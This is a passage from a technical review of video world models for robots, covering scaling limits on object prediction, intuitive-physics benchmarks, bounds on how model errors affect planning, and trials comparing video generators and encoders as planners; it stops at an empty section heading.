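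Dong and colleagues then made hands easier to draw by also giving the model coloured lines that showed the bones of the arms and fingers exactly where they would appear in each future frame. With 300 hours of video, this model drew hands as well as the earlier one did with about 15,000 hours. The added input cut the data needed for that quality by a factor of about 50, but the quality of both versions was approaching nearly the same limit.

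The trend in the object score was also clearer with the skeleton drawings. The score was about 0.44 at 300 hours, 0.49 at 3,000 and 0.53 at 30,000, so the gain from each tenfold increase was now shrinking.

| 16-billion-parameter model with skeleton drawings | Hands | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 10,000 hours | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Fitted limit with unlimited video | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Highest score the tracker can register | 0.93 | 0.90 |

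Quadrupling the number of parameters raised the limit for objects by 0.034 and barely changed the limit for hands. At that rate, the object limit would reach the hand limit after about six more quadruplings, or about 4,000 times as many parameters. This estimate uses only two model sizes, so it is better as an illustration than as a forecast.

Obvious failures include a spoon that stays on the table when the hand lifts, a rigid board that stretches, and a cucumber that vanishes after a hand passes in front of it. Some of the difference between the scores may come from object size, since an error of a few pixels reduces the overlap more for a small object than for a large one. The limits are also uncertain because models given more hours of video also trained for more steps. Dong and colleagues think this makes their limits too optimistic, because the models with less video were further from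 finishing training. On simulated scenes with large, rigid objects, fine-tuned models reached object scores of 0.70 to 0.79, so the limit of 0.57 applies to this kind of household work, not to world models in general.

### Possible or impossible?

Other tests can evaluate models whose training data is unknown. IntPhys 2, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses matched pairs of possible and impossible videos. In some pairs, a solid object stops at an obstacle in one video and passes through it in the other. Other pairs test the principles that objects continue to exist when hidden, move continuously and keep their properties. For a latent model, the video with the larger prediction error counts as the model's choice of the impossible one, and random guessing would score 50%.

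Progress has been slow. *GEOPHYS* (2026) lists 53.8% for the first V-JEPA and 57.5% for V-JEPA 2. Its own method, which analyses V-JEPA 2's features differently, reached 59.5% in June 2026, but the uncertainty is larger than the improvement. It also reports 93.3% for an ensemble of models chosen because they succeed on different pairs. That figure deserves caution, because if four people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 94% of pairs.

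*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) added sound to tests of intuitive physics. Its benchmark, IntPhys-X, requires matching sights to sounds. On the basic tasks, the paper's own model scored 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.3%. People scored between 84% and 99%.

A model can score low even if it has learned the rule. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that most tests average the prediction error over large parts of the video. A ball passing through a wall may affect only a few patches for a few frames, so harmless differences elsewhere can obscure its effect on the average.

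### Comparison with filmed experiments

Physics-IQ instead compares generated video with recordings of 66 real experiments involving solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets. Each experiment was filmed twice from three angles, and every recording lasts eight seconds. The model receives a description and either the first three seconds or only the last frame of those three seconds, then generates the remaining five seconds. Four measures compare where, when and how much things move, and how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

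Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (June 2026) reported a score of 43.8 for its largest model, the best direct result among the image-to-video systems it compared. Generating several videos and using a scoring model to choose one raised the score to 48.9, which is still less than half what repeating the experiment would score.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the 198 test videos and found unclear descriptions in 69 and irrelevant movement in 59. It corrected both and changed the scoring so that every experiment counts equally. The new ranking of six models had a correlation of only 0.46 with the old one, so about 4 of the 15 pairs of models changed order.

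*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) uses a language model to answer detailed questions about generated videos, scores objects and physics separately, and finds the same kind of gap as Dong and colleagues did. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.95 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics, and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. The physics scores are less reliable than the object scores, and their correlation with human ratings is 0.48.

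### Is the limit the data or the training objective?

One explanation for these results is that the models haven't seen enough variety. Kang and colleagues' results on new combinations support this explanation, as does the advantage of pretrained models in the lamp experiment. If it is right, training on video of more kinds of objects, materials and contacts should gradually eliminate the remaining errors.

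Alternatively, the models may be training on the wrong goal, because a loss that counts every pixel equally gives little weight to a small object such as a spoon. To address this, Dong and colleagues added extra noise to a diffusion model's training input around objects moving near the hands. The model then had to predict those objects from their surroundings and motion, rather than restore them from the traces that remain when there is little noise. With 30,000 hours of video, this raised the object score from 0.527 to 0.546. If their fitted curve holds, adding another 270,000 hours of video instead would have raised it to about 0.545. Even with the extra noise, objects still scored far below hands.

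However, giving more weight to errors on the same regions had almost no effect. This weighting should have helped if the simple version of the pixel argument were right and small objects merely counted too little.

Models that predict latent features have not shown a clear advantage either. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), the best classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's features scored 78.4% on IntPhys 2, and the best one for VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, scored 76.5%. The difference is probably a single test item, since all the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 51. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), Esmati, Nath and colleagues told possible from impossible videos more accurately using the internal activity of a video generator (81%) than using V-JEPA 2 (71%), averaged over two older tests, the original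 IntPhys and InfLevel. This result suggests that a generator can contain physical information that its videos do not show.

Some errors may occur because a single frame leaves out information the model needs. It doesn't show an object's weight or friction, and a hand hides the point where it touches a spoon. No amount of training video and no change of objective would let a model predict such cases exactly from one frame.

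No experiment so far separates these explanations. Kang and colleagues varied the data but not the objective. Dong and colleagues changed the training signal but kept the mix of environments roughly constant as they increased the hours of data. A better experiment would use a physics engine to make two video collections of equal length, one with few objects, weights and kinds of contact and the other with many. Researchers would train a pixel model and a latent model on each collection, with the same size and computing budget. They would then test all four models on the same unfamiliar objects, using identical small networks to read the predicted positions from each model in centimetres, so that pixel and latent models could be compared on the same measure.

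If performance is limited by too little variety in the training data, both kinds of model should improve greatly when trained on the varied collection and perform about equally well. If the training objective is the limit, the latent model should do better than the pixel model with either collection, and the pixel model should level off even with the varied one. Repeating the runs with each object's mass and friction as extra inputs would then show how much of the remaining error comes from information missing from the video.

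## Theory: how errors in a model become errors in a plan

Every model in these experiments gets some predictions wrong. The same small error can be harmless or can ruin the plan of an agent that relies on the prediction, depending mainly on how far ahead the agent plans and whether it can recover.

### Value and the discount factor

Theorists measure a policy by its value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less. If the agent starts in state s and receives reward r_t at step t,

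V(s) = E[r_0 + γ · r_1 + γ² · r_2 + …],

where E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 0.99 it counts for 90%.

If every reward is between 0 and 1, the value can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The same number roughly measures how many steps ahead matter, so it is often called the planning horizon.

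### The simulation lemma

The standard result on model errors is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Suppose a model has the right rewards but slightly wrong next-state probabilities. For each state and action, the model's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, and ε is the largest of these errors. For example, if a gripper drops a cup 2% of the time but the model predicts 1.5%, the probabilities of dropping and holding are each off by 0.005, so the error is 0.01.

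*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof for any fixed policy. Here P denotes the true probabilities, P̂ denotes the model's, and PV is the average of V over the possible next states.

1. Value is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. So V = R + γPV in the real world and V̂ = R + γP̂V̂ in the model.
2. Subtract one from the other. The rewards cancel, which leaves V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).
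3. The term with P − P̂ is the cost of one wrong prediction. The model has put a share ε/2 of the probability on the wrong states. At worst, this swaps the best possible state for the worst, a difference of 1/(1 − γ), so the term is at most γε / (2(1 − γ)).
4. The remaining term averages the value errors at the next states. If D is the largest value error anywhere, this term is at most γD.
5. Therefore D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

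The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears squared because the model can introduce a new error at every step and each error can affect all later rewards.

A planner picks the policy that scores best in the model. At worst, the model's estimate is too low by D for the truly best policy and too high by D for the chosen one, so the agent loses at most 2D. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so it rules out almost nothing.

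Part of the problem is the proof. It lets the model misplace a fresh 0.5% of the probability at every step, which adds up to more than 100% after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a share (1 − ε/2)^t remains after t steps, or 37% after 200. This gives a tighter bound:

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.01. A bound larger than the highest possible value gives no information.

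| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Largest loss, original bound | Largest loss, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 66 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 1,666 |

### Why real losses are often smaller

Lobel and Parr also show that no better bound on D is possible, using an example where the error does as much damage as it can. In the real world, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The model wrongly predicts a 0.5% chance per step of moving to another state that gives no reward and has no exit. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 67. The gap is this large because every error lowers the estimate and the agent in the model can never return to the rewarding state.

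Few tasks are like this. Many errors also leave the ranking of plans unchanged. If a model scores every plan 33 points too low, the agent still chooses the same plan it would have chosen with accurate scores.

The lemma also ignores how far apart two states are. The robot hand on a stiff rail, for example, moved 8 cm when the model predicted 10 cm. Those are different states, so the predicted and true distributions don't overlap and ε takes its maximum value of 2. The bound is then uninformative, yet the hand kept approaching its goal because the system replanned after every move.

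The lemma still applies when an agent replans, because it already assumes a policy that responds to the true state at each step. But replanning explains why typical losses are far below the worst case, because the agent only needs the model to be accurate for a few steps at a time. *HaM-World* (2026), which describes a latent world model for control tasks, tested this by changing the length of the plans without retraining the model. The best length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. With 20 steps, scores on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than with the usual six steps, although planning took at least three times as long.

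### Less accurate models call for shorter plans

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why looking further ahead can make a plan worse. They separate two discount factors. The task fixes γ_true, which determines how much later rewards really count. The planner can use a smaller one, γ_plan, and so ignore distant consequences. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a model estimated from n samples of each action in each state, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − p,

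loss ≤ (γ_true − γ_plan) / ((1 − γ_true)(1 − γ_plan)) + 2/(1 − γ_plan)² · √(ln(2SAΠ/p) / 2n).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ_plan under some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from planning short-sightedly, which shrinks to zero as γ_plan approaches γ_true. The second term is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, which grows with γ_plan and shrinks with more data. The best planning horizon is therefore usually intermediate, and it gets longer as the model improves.

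This is a form of overfitting. The chance that a bad policy looks best because of a quirk in the data grows with Π, the number of candidate policies. At γ_plan = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal (barring ties) and errors in the transition probabilities can't mislead the planner. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates when the horizon is long enough.

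The bound is too loose to give useful numbers, but experiments support the pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with γ_true = 0.99 and estimated models from 5 to 50 short recordings. The best γ_plan rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65 on average, which corresponds to looking about three steps ahead instead of 100. These problems probably favour short plans, because random transitions quickly erase the effect of any one action.

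Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a planner that used an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of rollouts. Its best planning depth increased as they raised the number of rollouts from 5,000 to 100,000. So a shorter horizon can also compensate for limited search.

How much an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on the task. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) derive bounds on this loss that depend on how much the choice of action changes the next state and how much value varies between states. If actions barely affect what happens next, an agent loses little by considering only the immediate reward. They also find that short horizons may be especially helpful when the agent can't observe the full state, as when it sees only through a camera.

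RoboJEPA's obstacle task, by contrast, needed five-step plans and a model trained on longer rollouts. The planning horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that estimates how quickly errors accumulate around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable.

### How a planner finds a model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, so it favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose a robot has one familiar plan worth 7 points, which the model predicts exactly. It can also try unfamiliar plans that are actually worth 5 points each, but the model's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.

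If the planner tests 10 unfamiliar plans, the highest predicted score among them will average about 6.5, so the planner will usually choose the familiar plan. If it tests 1,000, the highest predicted score will average about 8.2, so the planner will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar plan and get 5 points instead of 7. A more thorough search with the same model therefore leads to a worse decision.

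Training a policy inside the model creates the same problem. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player, for example, found movements that stopped the monsters from firing. A new policy can also lead to situations unlike the training data, and models are usually less accurate there. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accounts for this in a second version of the simulation lemma, whose bound has one term for the model's error and another for how much the policy being evaluated differs from the policy that collected the data.

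Three remedies are common, and many systems combine them.

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same dataset, with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. The models tend to agree where the data contains many examples and disagree elsewhere. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials* (2018), Chua, Calandra and colleagues used a planner that scored each plan by its average result across an ensemble. But models with the same design and data can make the same mistake. If no recording contains a glass door, all of them may predict that a robot can drive through one.

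**Penalties for uncertainty.** The planner lowers a plan's score where the model is unreliable, for example in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) did this for policies trained entirely on recorded data. In the example above, subtracting twice the standard deviation reduces the best unfamiliar score from 8.2 to 6.2, so the planner returns to the familiar plan. Jamieson, in a University of Washington course on reinforcement-learning theory, shows that a suitable penalty makes the loss depend only on how well the data cover the best policy, rather than on how well they cover both that policy and whichever one the planner chose. But a large penalty also rules out good plans that nobody has recorded.

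Short rollouts give a model's errors little time to grow. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues trained a policy on rollouts that start from real recorded states and run for only a few steps, sometimes just one. The policy still sees situations from every stage of the task because the recorded states cover them. A planner that stops early also needs an estimate of what will happen afterwards, so many systems learn a value function and add its estimate to the end of each rollout.

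### A model only has to get value right

So far, ε has counted every error in the next-state probabilities, whether or not it affects the reward. But a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) puts it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues made this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. A model is value equivalent to the real world if, for every policy and every v in those sets, it gives the same result for

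expected reward now + γ · expected v(next state).

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, worth 4 points, or state B, worth 6. A model that always predicts a third state C, worth 5, gets the next state wrong every time, but its expected value is right, so the error does not harm the plan. If the task changes so that A is worth 0 while B and C keep their values, the true average falls to 3 but the model still gives 5. Grimm and colleagues show that fewer models qualify as the set of policies and value functions they must give correct results for grows, until only a perfect model of the environment remains.

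MuZero, which Google DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), shows how far a model built for value can go. It has three learned parts:

- an encoder, which turns recent observations into a hidden state;
- a dynamics network, which takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state;
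- a prediction network, which estimates a hidden state's value and which actions are promising.

Before each move, MuZero searches a tree of possible action sequences, using the dynamics network to step forward and the prediction network to evaluate where each branch leads. During training, it runs the model forward for five steps along the actions an agent actually took. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with the later results, and the suggested actions with those from the search. The training doesn't require the hidden state to reproduce the board or the screen.

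MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero used the exact rules to look ahead. It also set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. So a planner can be very strong even if its model can't reproduce what the game looks like. But DeepMind trained a separate model for each game, and each game had a clear reward. A model for a household robot with many possible goals would have to keep more detail.

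Visual fidelity isn't sufficient either, since GameNGen's frames still looked like Doom when the player's position was wrong.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues named the underlying problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Developers usually train a model to assign high probability to the next state and then use it to obtain reward, but better predictions don't guarantee more reward. In simulated control tasks, they often found only a weak relationship between a model's accuracy on recorded data and the reward a planner earned with it. They also altered the weights of one model so that the planner did much worse while the model's accuracy on the data hardly changed. RoboJEPA's developers saw a similar mismatch when prediction error fell smoothly but planning around obstacles didn't improve with it.

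One response is to give more weight to the data that matters for the task. Lambert and colleagues improved planning in a simple balancing task by emphasising data close to a good trajectory. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the simulation lemma. Since Lobel and Parr's bound can't be tightened, further gains have to come from changing what the model is trained to do. But a model fitted closely to one task or policy may be wrong for the next.

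### Does a general agent have to contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the problem from the other direction. They start with an agent that is good at many tasks and prove that its policy must contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. They make four assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
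- The agent observes the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

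√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. Making the goals about four times as long would halve this limit. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable even if its policy contains little information about rare events, such as an occasional gripper slip.

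In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a sticky drawer opens on 70% of pulls, and a robot will pull it 20 times. The robot can aim for at most r successes or for more than r, and its first action shows which it has chosen. For r = 13, "at most" has a 39% chance and "more than" has 61%. For r = 14, the chances are 58% and 42%. A robot that always picks the better bet will switch from "more than" to "at most" when r goes from 13 to 14, so an observer can infer that the drawer opens about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state, action and result reconstructs the whole model.

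Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound didn't apply. The reconstructed model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. But the paper proves that the method can't work for an agent that pursues only immediate results, because such an agent can act optimally without its policy revealing anything useful about the transition probabilities.

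Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is true in a limited sense. As they acknowledge, the theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A network that maps observations straight to actions could satisfy the theorem without predicting a future state. The theorem also doesn't show that training a separate world model first would take less data or compute. And the goals in the proof are close to direct questions about probabilities, so it is less surprising that good answers reveal those probabilities.

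*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, the paper shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as goals get longer.

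The theorem also extends to agents that can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to them. An agent that can't tell states apart can wander at random until it happens to meet its goal, without any sign that it has. Only its first choice, between the two bets, depends on the transition probabilities. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if goals had to be reached quickly, since random wandering would no longer be optimal.

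It also depends on defining goals by the true state of the world. Cifuentes points out that an agent can be optimal without a model of the underlying world if its goals concern only what it observes. RoboJEPA's goals are of this kind because each is a photograph. If two mugs look identical but one is full, a robot could match the photograph with either, so its success would not show whether it can predict a spill.

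## Planning trials: does a better-looking simulator give better plans?

In theory, a planner only needs a model that ranks its options correctly, which is why MuZero could win at chess with a model that was never trained to reconstruct the board. Planning trials test whether visual quality matters as little when the world model is a video generator and the agent is a robot. Researchers keep the tasks, planner and search budget the same, change only the world model, and count how many tasks the agent completes.

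The agent has to work in closed loop. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) considers this a better test for robots because it exposes compounding errors. Success rates, unlike prediction errors, also allow comparisons between models with different encoders.

### One planner, twelve generators

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *World-In-World*, ran such a trial with twelve image and video generators on four tasks, all in simulated buildings or with a simulated robot arm:

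- recognising an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle (551 episodes);
- finding the place where a given photograph was taken (144 episodes);
- exploring a home to answer a question, such as how many cushions are on the red sofa (184 questions);
- pushing buttons, sliding a block, fitting an object onto a peg and stacking cups with the arm (200 episodes).

At each decision, Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can also read images, proposes two to five action sequences. The world model generates a video of each one, and Qwen uses the videos to pick a sequence. The agent carries out some or all of it, observes the result and starts again. Some world models accept only text and others accept camera paths or actions, so a translation layer converts the same moves into the format each model accepts.

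Zhang and colleagues tested several generators both as released and after further training. The training used about 40,000 examples of moves and the views that followed, recorded in other buildings. The table gives success rates for two of the tasks. Without a world model, Qwen scored 50.3% on recognition and 35.4% on navigation.

| Generator (parameters) | Recognition, as released | Recognition, after action training | Navigation, as released | Navigation, after action training |
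|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD (1.5 billion) | 57.7% | 61.0% | 40.3% | 43.1% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (2 billion) | 55.4% | 60.3% | 36.8% | 41.7% |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion) | 58.3% | 62.6% | 38.2% | 45.1% |
| Wan2.2 (14 billion) | 59.5% | 62.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Runway Gen-4 (not published) | 64.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

One of Zhang and colleagues' three conclusions is that visual quality doesn't ensure success. They scored the videos with networks that predict how people would rate an image, and found only a loose relationship between these scores and recognition success. Success was more clearly related to "controllability", which they measured as the similarity between the predicted view and the real view after the same action. This measure also compares images, so images still matter, but a sharp, attractive image doesn't help the agent if it shows the wrong corridor.

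They also conclude that training on action data helps more than switching to a better video generator. On recognition, the small SVD model with action training beat both of the much larger Wan models without it. Wan2.1 also improved with more examples, from 60.3% after 400 to 63.3% after 80,000. Training it on 40,000 examples took only 74 GPU-hours. But the best recognition score in the table belongs to Runway Gen-4, a commercial generator with no action training. So a better generator can also help, at least when the task is to identify something in a picture.

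The third conclusion is that more search at decision time helps. When Zhang and colleagues raised the average number of simulations per recognition episode from 3 to 11, SVD's success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. Part of this gain may come from the extra generated views themselves rather than from better moves, because Qwen also uses those views as evidence when it names the object.

Many of the differences between generators are small. In navigation, action training gave Wan2.1 ten more successes in 144 episodes. Changing how the planner scored its options had a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Qwen's scores with a simple measure of how similar each predicted view was to the goal photograph, SVD's navigation score rose from 43.1% to 47.9%, higher than any generator in the table reached with Qwen.

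World models helped least with the robot arm. Qwen alone succeeded in 44.5% of episodes, and the best world model raised this to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200. In a second experiment, adding SVD to a diffusion policy, which generates arm movements by removing noise, raised its success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%. Zhang and colleagues had removed the policy's text input to make its proposals more varied, so the policy alone had no information about which target the instruction named. Qwen had the instruction when it chose among the simulated results, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

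### Commercial video models and robot models

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) compared 14 models on tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. The commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored 0.66 and 0.68 for image quality, while Ctrl-World, a model built for robots, scored 0.35. The order reversed for how closely the arm's path in the video matched the real one, with Ctrl-World scoring 0.48 and the two commercial models 0.12 each.

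Among the models built for robots, those that take text instructions scored only 0.07 to 0.21 on the arm's path, while the three that take robot commands scored 0.29 to 0.48. The comparison favours models with public training code, because Shang and colleagues fine-tuned those on 2,000 videos from the same simulator. The commercial models did well on some measures of physics. Veo 3.1 had the highest score for plausible contact between robot and object, although a language model assigned those scores after watching the videos.

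Shang and colleagues tested the usefulness of six of the models in two ways. They used each model to generate 25 training examples per task for π0.5, the instruction-following policy that RoboJEPA's developers used for comparison. They also used each model as a planner. The model generated what should happen next, and a second network converted the model's internal features into robot actions. The tasks were adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell, with 100 trials each.

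| Model | Image quality | Policy trained on its data: bottle | Policy trained on its data: bell | Used as planner: bottle | Used as planner: bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 0.46 | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |
| Vidar | 0.41 | 13% | 53% | 2% | 19% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.39 | 15% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| RoboMaster | 0.35 | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 0.33 | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.23 | 7% | 21% | 10% | 20% |

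π0.5 succeeded 77% of the time with the bottle and 66% with the bell when trained on real data, compared with 2% and 5% without training on these tasks. Training on generated data usually worked better than no training on these tasks, and data from two models worked better than real data on the bell task. No model came close to the trained policy when used as a planner.

Shang and colleagues combined their 16 video measures into one score. This score correlated at 0.83 with human ratings, 0.60 with the success of the trained policies and 0.36 with planning success. They conclude that good video doesn't reliably lead to good plans. They are probably right, but six models are too few to measure the relationship. If the planning correlation uses only those six, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9.

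Across the six models in the table, image quality alone has a correlation of about 0.8 with the average success of the trained policies but only 0.2 with planning success, which fits less well with Shang and colleagues' conclusion. Better images may therefore matter more for training data than for planning. Shang and colleagues could have checked this with Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, but they left both models out of the two tests of usefulness. In the planning test, each model produced one prediction and the robot followed it, without any search.

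### Which features make planning easier?

Latent planners don't generate images, so the equivalent choice is which encoder to use. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) compared four video encoders of the same size. They froze each encoder and trained a small predictor on top of it, always with the same design and 3.2 million parameters. They also used the same planner for each, a cross-entropy search that tested 100 plans in each of three rounds. The encoders were public versions, so they differed in image resolution, clip length and training video.

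The agent controlled a robot arm in the Meta-World simulator, where it had to open a drawer and close a door. The "degraded" column averages tests with noise, artificial snow and missing patches. The last column gives results for opening a window, which none of the predictors had trained on.

| Encoder | What it learned to do in training | Clean images | Degraded images | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
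| V-JEPA 2.1 | predict features of hidden parts of a video | 98.3% | 46.1% | 87.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | predict features of hidden parts of a video | 96.7% | 22.2% | 85.0% |
| VideoMAEv2 | reconstruct hidden pixels | 35.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| VideoPrism | match videos with text and fill in hidden parts | 31.7% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

Each clean score comes from 60 episodes, so luck can't explain a gap of more than 60 points, though it can explain many smaller leads in this field. For example, *VIScore* (2026) reports that its own latent model scored best on three standard tasks with the usual random seed, but only matched a competitor with three new seeds.

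The encoder result supports latent prediction as a way to train an encoder. It doesn't show that planning with latent features beats planning with generated video, because all four systems planned with latent features. Pixel reconstruction also can't be the whole problem, since VideoPrism did about as badly as VideoMAEv2.

Alrasheed and colleagues also repeated some tests with an untrained predictor, whose forecasts were worthless. With V-JEPA 2 and clean images, the arm still closed the door in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 28 for the trained predictor. It never opened the drawer, though it did so every time with the trained predictor. The door task, which accounts for half of V-JEPA 2's clean score, is therefore weak evidence about its world model. The planner also had help, because it followed a series of intermediate images from a successful run instead of a single goal photograph.

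Prediction accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap. After five predicted steps, a simple readout of the object's position was off by 19 mm on average with V-JEPA 2.1 and 22 mm with VideoMAEv2, yet one system almost always succeeded and the other usually failed. A likely explanation is that the planner scores plans by the distance between features, and in some encoders that distance may be a poor measure of progress on the task.

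### Correcting a generated video

A video generator can also suggest a plan by showing the task being completed, but the robot may be unable to do what the video shows. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, use a second, latent world model to correct such a plan. The video generator receives the starting image and the goal image and fills in the frames between them. An encoder turns the frames into features, and the program then searches for states z and actions a that minimise

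λ_v · (distance from the video) + λ_g · (distance from the goal) + λ_r · Σ‖a_t‖²,

subject to z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), where f is the latent world model and each λ is a weight. (The full version gives f a few earlier states as well.) In words: stay close to the video, end at the goal and avoid large movements, but only pass through states that the world model considers reachable. The program enforces the last condition gradually, so the video shapes the plan early on and the world model has the final say. The agent carries out one action and plans again.

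Ziakas and colleagues compared this with a network that converts the video directly into actions. They tested both on Push-T, the block-pushing task, and Wall, where an agent has to get around a barrier. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes with goals 25 steps away.

| Video used as a guide | Push-T, converted directly | Push-T, corrected | Wall, converted directly | Wall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
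| Generated, model as released | 0% | 56% | 30% | 86% |
| Generated, model fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations | 10% | 80% | 40% | 94% |
| Recording of an expert | 52% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| The same recording, heavily blurred | 2% | 82% | 0% | 94% |

The blurred recordings are the clearest test of whether visual quality matters. Averaging ten frames at a time badly blurs a video but preserves the objects' real motion. After correction, the blurred recordings led to an 82% success rate on Push-T, compared with 56% for sharp videos from the released generator, which often showed impossible motion.

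Planning with a bad video can also be worse than planning without one. With the released generator, removing the video from the method raised success on Push-T from 56% to 68%. An ordinary cross-entropy search with the same latent model and no video reached 74%. Distance also remained a problem, since even expert recordings led to success only 36% of the time at 80 steps.

### Letting the planner see what happened

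Some systems plan entirely inside generated video. In *WorldGuide* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a planner receives an image and a goal, such as cooking fried rice, and writes the next step in words. A video model generates a clip of that step. The planner takes the clip as input and either writes another step or marks the task as complete.

Deria and colleagues removed the clips from the planner's input while leaving the video model unchanged, so the planner had a record of the steps it had requested but no evidence of whether they had happened. Task success was 33.3% with the clips, 14.7% without them, and 11.7% when the whole plan was fixed in advance. Feedback helps because the video model often fails to carry out a step, and a planner that can detect the failure can request the step again.

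The written plans were much better than the videos. A language model judged that 86% of the plans made without the clips would have worked if carried out correctly, and 92% of those made with them. Even when the planner used correct reference steps, success reached only 38.8%, so most failures came from the video model. Image quality was again a poor predictor of task success, as TempAct, a competing system, scored highest on image quality but completed 4% of the tasks.

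These success rates are based on another AI model's assessment of the generated videos. No one tested whether the steps would work on a robot or in a simulator, so the experiment is good evidence that feedback helps during planning but weak evidence about real cooking.

### What search costs

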